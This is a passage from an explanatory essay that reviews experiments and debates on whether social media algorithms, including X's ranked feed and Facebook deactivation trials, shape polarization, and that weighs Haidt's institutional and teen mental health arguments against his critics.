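Only 24% of participants began on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than the rest. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not change the results. But people who opt out of the default may also differ in ways that a survey misses, such as a desire for control, so their reaction to the algorithm may not be typical.

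About 85% of participants said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Most of the evidence on compliance is self-reported, but the researchers could check those who ran the extension, and 89% of them had complied. Lapses would normally make the measured effect too small. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats hardly changed, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

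It is not clear why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggested that it promotes whatever gets the most engagement, which in that setting happened to be conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. They also say that the effects depend on what a platform's owner wants. The engagement explanation fits the precursor claim better, because nobody would have chosen the political result, whereas if the effects depend on the owner's wishes, influence passes to the owner.

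### Moving hostile posts up and down

Chronological and ranked feeds differ in many ways at once, so swapping one for the other can't show which posts matter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of post. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X and sent the posts to a large language model, which checked the political ones for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The extension then reordered the feed, which added about three seconds the first time the feed opened.

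The trial ran for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, with three days of normal use followed by seven of treatment. The 1,256 people who completed it were in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91%. In the second, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%.

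The day after the trial ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so either estimate would be weak evidence alone. Together they are more convincing, because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the published version, gives the effect as two points and reports no detectable difference between the parties.

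The researchers measured warmth towards the opposing party, which is only half of affective polarization as usually defined. The sample also made an effect easier to find, since all the participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and had at least 5% political or social content in their feeds. Seeing more hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers found no emotional effect in the survey afterwards. They did not test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that survey.

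Piccardi and colleagues suggest that platforms could demote hostile posts at little commercial cost, because they found no significant change in engagement. But the trial was too small to establish this. People shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and a company would care about a drop that large if it were real.

Researchers can use this method without a platform's permission. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, noted that companies rarely cooperate with such experiments and that, even when they do, later changes to the platform may invalidate the findings. Independent researchers can't prevent those changes either, but they can repeat the test after the algorithm changes.

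### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Guess and colleagues found that swapping a ranked feed for a chronological one, or the reverse, changed affective polarization. On X, the change was in opinions about policy and the news. People can come to care more about immigration, or think worse of Zelensky, without liking the other party any less.

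The same distinction matters when comparing the shift of 0.12 s.d. on X with the limit of 0.12 s.d. in the like-minded sources trial. The outcomes in Nyhan and colleagues' trial, such as ideological extremity, mostly measure whether liberals and conservatives move apart, whereas the index on X measures whether people move to the right. If everyone moved right by the same amount, conservatives would become more extreme and liberals more moderate, and average extremity might not change. The match between the two numbers is a coincidence, and neither result refutes the other.

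Affective polarization did change in the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, and this can't be because the trial was more sensitive. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, a change of two degrees is 0.1 standard deviations, which both the like-minded sources trial and the X trial should have detected. A better explanation is how much hostile content each trial removed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of a category of hostile posts that had made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. When Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources, the share of uncivil posts fell by only about a tenth. Facebook's chronological feed reduced incivility by much more, but it also showed people more political content and more untrustworthy content, which may have offset the benefit.

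X's algorithm similarly promoted both activists and entertainment, and Gauthier and colleagues found that it had no overall effect on feelings about the parties. Hostile posts can make people dislike the other side, but that doesn't mean switching on X's algorithm in 2023 did, since it also changed other things in the feed.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, although the two teams classified posts differently. An algorithm has more scope to change political opinions when more of the posts it ranks are political.

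Gauthier and colleagues argue that the Meta trial may have found no effect from switching the algorithm off because, after years of use, it had already influenced whom people followed. They also found no effect from switching off X's algorithm, which supports this explanation, but it may not fully apply to Facebook. X's ranked feed adds posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, while Facebook's feed in 2020 drew mainly on users' existing friends, pages and groups. Reshares could still introduce someone to a new page, but Facebook's algorithm had fewer chances to change whom people followed.

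A direct test would give a ranked feed to Facebook users who had never had one, but there were probably few such people left by 2020. Deactivation experiments avoid part of the problem, because people who leave a platform stop seeing both the accounts they follow and the posts the algorithm selects.

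## The dispute between Jonathan Haidt and his critics

### Haidt's argument about institutions

Jonathan Haidt of New York University published two essays in *The Atlantic* in 2022 that blame social media mainly for damaging institutions. That kind of damage reaches people whether or not they have an account. Someone whom researchers pay to leave Facebook is still exposed to it, because their senator, newspaper editor and employer all stay on the platform.

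In the first essay, *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid* (2022), Haidt traces the change to Facebook's "Like" button and Twitter's "Retweet" button, both added in 2009. Facebook then copied the retweet with "Share", which reached smartphones in 2012. Clicks on its buttons gave Facebook the data for its ranking algorithm. Haidt compares the result to handing out a billion dart guns, because anyone could now hurt anyone else in public with almost no effort or risk.

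Haidt argues that most people don't want to attack others online. He cites eight studies by the political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, who found that being online doesn't make most people more hostile but lets a small aggressive minority reach far more victims. He also cites a survey of 8,000 Americans that sorted them into seven political groups. The groups furthest to the left and right made up only 14% of the population but were the most likely to share political content.

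Haidt argues that professors, editors and party officials see what happens to colleagues who dissent and keep quiet out of fear, so their institutions stop correcting their own mistakes. He calls this "structural stupidity". One of his examples is David Shor, a progressive analyst who in 2020 tweeted a study suggesting that violent protests had reduced the Democratic vote in the 1960s. His employer, Civis Analytics, dismissed him after an outcry, though the company denies that the tweet was the reason. Haidt also says that threats have pushed many moderate Republicans in Congress to quit or go silent.

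If Haidt is right, social media could damage a democracy without changing many people's opinions. A legislator whose views haven't changed might still vote against a compromise because supporting it would bring outrage within hours. That would fit the small effects in most of the feed experiments. But Haidt relies heavily on examples, and a count of how often people in institutions censored themselves before and after 2009 would be much better evidence. His story is also largely about people attacking other people. Algorithms help spread the attacks, but activists and trolls gain the influence.

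### Meta's reply and the open review

Meta's head of research, Raychoudhury (2022), replied the same month in *What the Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy and Daily Life*. She pointed out that polarization had been rising in some countries before Facebook existed and had fallen in others while Facebook use grew. Americans' trust in government had been declining since Watergate. She also cited a Harvard study of the 2020 campaign to discredit postal voting, which found that political elites and the mass media drove the campaign and social media played a secondary role. But she accepted that platform design might contribute to the strident tone of some online debate.

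Meta had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Haidt's claim about polarization was fairly modest. In his second essay, *Yes, Social Media Really Is Undermining Democracy* (2022), he wrote that social media might not be "the primary cause of polarization", though it was an important one. He did think it was the primary cause of structural stupidity. His view of polarization was close to that of five researchers whose 2021 review appears in Tech Policy Press' *The politics of social media research*. They thought social media was unlikely to be the main driver but was often "a key facilitator".

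Haidt had also invited other researchers to check his reading of the evidence, in a shared document he opened in 2021 with Chris Bail, a more sceptical sociologist at Duke University. *Social Media and Political Dysfunction* (Haidt and Bail, 2021) split the subject into seven questions and listed studies on each side. By June 2022, according to CJR's *Have the dangers of social media been overstated?* (2022), 11 studies suggested that social media polarizes people, while 14 suggested that it doesn't or were inconclusive. On whether it creates echo chambers, the counts were 10 and 25. Haidt said the exercise had persuaded him that echo chambers were probably less widespread than he once thought.

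Haidt and Bail warn readers not to declare a winner by counting studies, and their own list shows why. One study they list under "yes" for polarization is a survey in which social media users reported seeing more political disagreement than non-users did. But people can see disagreement without becoming hostile, and echo chambers should expose them to less of it.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), another study on the list, bears directly on Haidt's argument. It analysed 2.7 million posts by news organizations and members of Congress, and found that users shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about their own. That gives politicians a reason to attack the other side, though the study didn't test whether they had actually become more hostile in response. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's role in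 the 2020 election* makes the related objection that Meta's trials did not test whether optimizing for engagement encourages people to produce divisive content. A trial that changes one reader's feed does not change the incentives of the people writing the posts.

### Paying people to quit

Meta's reply cited work by the Stanford economist Matthew Gentzkow. When Haidt emailed him about it, Gentzkow noted that Meta had left out another of his papers, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), which Haidt then used in his second essay. In that experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen users to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. An overall index of the users' polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations, mainly because their views on policy moved closer together. Their feelings about the two parties did not detectably change.

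A much larger trial followed as part of the 2020 project with Meta. For *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random group on each platform to leave for the six weeks before the election, while the control group left for only the first week. On both platforms, the effects on affective polarization and on disagreement over issues were close to zero, and the estimates were precise.

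Leaving Facebook did not detectably change overall political knowledge, but people who left seemed to know less about general news and may also have believed less misinformation. Their reported votes favored Donald Trump slightly less. This shift was in the same direction as the one on X, but it missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Turnout did not change, but people who left either platform participated less in politics, mostly because they did less online. In a later paper on the same trial, the researchers reported that emotional well-being improved slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram.

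Two trials outside the United States make the evidence less clear. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) describe one in Bosnia and Herzegovina and report their own from the 2022 French presidential election.

| Effect of leaving Facebook | Polarization | News knowledge | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 (four weeks) | Fell by 0.16 s.d. | Fell by 0.19 s.d. | Rose by 0.09 s.d. |
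| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 (about a week) | Rose, between ethnic groups | Fell | Rose |
| United States, 2020 (six weeks) | No detectable change | No detectable change overall | Rose by 0.06 s.d. |
| France, 2022 (about three weeks) | No detectable change overall | Fell | Rose slightly |

The Bosnian trial took place around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. The researchers suspected that people who stayed on Facebook saw expressions of regret from other ethnic groups, while those who left talked mostly with their own group. If so, whether Facebook divides people depends partly on who they would talk to without it.

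The French result is weaker evidence because the trial could have missed an effect as large as the American one in 2018. With 2,246 participants, it could detect effects of about 0.14 s.d., but many people did not fully comply. In the group that Arceneaux and colleagues asked only to deactivate, about 38% said midway through that they had not checked their feed at all.

Quitting a platform removes its algorithm, but also friends' posts, groups, advertisements and arguments in the comments. It also frees time, some of which people in the 2018 trial spent watching television. The fall in polarization in that trial could have come from any of these changes, so it doesn't show that the algorithm was to blame. The null result from 2020 is more informative about the algorithm, because it measures the combined effect of all these changes. Facebook's algorithm did little to polarize the average participant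 during those weeks, unless another part of the platform was reducing polarization by the same amount.

Haidt therefore can't rely much on the 2018 experiment. The later one was far larger and came from some of the same researchers. The two trials don't weaken his argument about institutions, because neither tested it.

### What a trial on individuals can't detect

David Garcia of the University of Konstanz raised this problem when the first results from Meta's project appeared. He said in CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023) that the trials changed the experience of individuals, whereas polarization is "a collective phenomenon". Haidt and Rausch (2026) make the same argument about teenagers in *Social Media Is Harming Young People*, saying that experiments on individuals miss what happened when a whole generation moved its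 social life online.

Suppose people in some country would rate their trust in the legislature at 50 out of 100 if social media did not exist. Social media makes legislators afraid to compromise, so little gets done and everyone's trust falls by 10 points, even among people who have never had an account. Reading one's own feed lowers trust by 1 more point. Researchers now pay a random group of users to quit. The quitters report a trust of 40, because they still live under the same legislature, and those who keep using social media report 39. The trial finds an effect of 1 point when the true effect is 11. A larger sample would measure the 1 point more precisely but still not detect the other 10.

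Suppose that in a second country social media has had no effect on the legislature, but a long recession has cut trust from 50 to 40. As in the first country, reading one's own feed lowers trust by 1 point. The same trial would produce the same figures, 40 and 39, in both countries, so a small effect is not evidence for or against collective harm. The collective effect, which the trial doesn't measure, could even be a benefit. Haidt himself credits social media with making it easier to hold powerful people to account, and thinks the #MeToo movement would have achieved much less without it.

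The objection is valid, but it only shows that Haidt's claim needs to be tested by comparing whole communities or countries.

### Comparing countries and generations

Haidt's main source at this level is a review of 496 articles on digital media and democracy by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues. He cited it as a working paper, and it appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. In established democracies, use of digital media tended to go with lower political trust, more populism and more polarization. In autocracies and newer democracies, it often went with more political participation and better access to information.

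Most of these articles report correlations, which could arise because people who already distrust the government spend more time online. Brendan Nyhan, who led the like-minded sources trial, thought the studies in the review that could identify causes were very mixed. Many also compare individuals within one country, so they have the same limitation as the trials. Digital media is also a much wider category than ranked feeds. The review shows a worrying pattern in rich democracies, but it doesn't show that feed algorithms caused it.

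Two studies by Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro fit poorly with the claim that social media is the main cause of polarization. Bruns relies on the first, from 2017, for the comparison between heavy and light internet users. That study combined eight measures of polarization among American adults and found that polarization had increased more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who used the internet and social media far more.

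Haidt's collective argument could partly explain why older people became more partisan, since the politicians and television presenters they watched may have been reacting to Twitter. But television could also have made them more partisan without Twitter's influence. Andy Guess, who worked on the Meta trials, said in Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that television seems to have somewhat stronger political effects than social media, and that Americans still spend much more time watching it.

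The second study tracked affective polarization in 12 wealthy countries over about four decades. Polarization rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries, and fell in the remaining six. Social media spread through all 12 countries, so by itself it can't explain why polarization rose in some and fell in others. It might still worsen polarization in a country with other problems, such as two hostile parties and partisan cable news.

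Haidt objected that the study fitted straight lines through several decades of data, while his argument concerned a sudden change in the early 2010s. A line that slopes gently down over forty years could hide a sharp upward turn at the end. He asked Gentzkow whether the lines could bend around that time, and Gentzkow replied that there was too little data after 2010 for a reliable answer. The study therefore doesn't refute Haidt's claim about the 2010s, but it doesn't show the upward turn that would support him either. It does count against the simpler claim that social media is the main reason Americans came to dislike each other, since that trend began decades before the Like button existed.

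### The quarrel over teenagers

Haidt is now better known for *The Anxious Generation* (2024), which blames smartphones and social media for the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed the book in *Nature* and called the evidence equivocal. She argued that most of it was correlational, that already troubled teenagers may use social media more, and that alarm about screens could distract from the real causes. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson could not distinguish social media's average effect on mental health from zero.

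Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch wrote a commentary arguing that nobody should use Ferguson's analysis to settle the question. They think averages like his blend outcomes and trials that researchers should keep apart. For example, giving up a habit can make people feel worse at first, so a very short trial may miss a later benefit. Haidt and Rausch prefer a 2025 analysis of longer trials, which found that cutting down on social media improved well-being by about 0.22 standard deviations. They calculate that an improvement of this size across a population would reduce clinical depression by about a third.

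The arithmetic is sound. On the scale they use, about 7.7% of people score low enough to suggest depression, and moving everyone up by 0.22 standard deviations leaves about 5%. But the estimate assumes that everyone benefits equally and that results from short trials with young adults apply to teenagers. Participants also know that they have cut down and may expect to feel better. In the 2020 deactivation trial, the effect on Facebook users was only about a quarter as large, though most of them were well past their teens. On Instagram, the benefit was mainly among women under 25, which fits Haidt's view better.

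In 2026 Haidt and Rausch argued that the evidence had become strong enough to conclude that social media is unsafe for adolescents, by the standard of a civil trial, in which a claim only has to be more likely true than not. They treated whether it caused the rise in mental illness during the 2010s as a separate question that is harder to settle. They thought it was probably a substantial cause but accepted that their evidence didn't prove it. They still directed readers to Odgers's review as the main rebuttal that journalists cite. Some of the disagreement is about how much proof to demand before acting, which more data won't resolve.

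They also cite research that avoids the problem with individual trials. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so Braghieri and colleagues (2022) could compare whole campuses. Symptoms of mental illness increased soon after Facebook arrived. This is some of the best evidence of collective harm, but Facebook launched its News Feed only in September 2006, so a social network can apparently harm a community without a feed algorithm.

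Harming people's well-being is also different from reducing their influence. Cigarettes harmed millions of smokers without making any decisions for them. In the deactivation experiments, people who left Facebook were slightly happier but took less part in politics. A finding that Instagram makes girls depressed would be a good reason to regulate Instagram, but it would be little evidence about whether people are losing influence to AI.

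The two claims are closest in cases where people want to stop using social media and can't. According to Haidt and Rausch, Facebook's own research found that 12.5% of users used social media compulsively, in ways that affected their sleep, work or relationships. They also describe a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in which college students wanted to be paid to quit social media alone but would have paid to have most other students quit along with them. Each student stays because the others do, even though many would prefer that nobody used it.

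That is a real loss of collective control, but it can happen without an algorithm, and a law could in principle end it. Several American states have tried to restrict children's access to social media. By spring 2024, CJR reported, federal courts had blocked the laws in Ohio and Arkansas because restricting access to social media also restricts access to speech.
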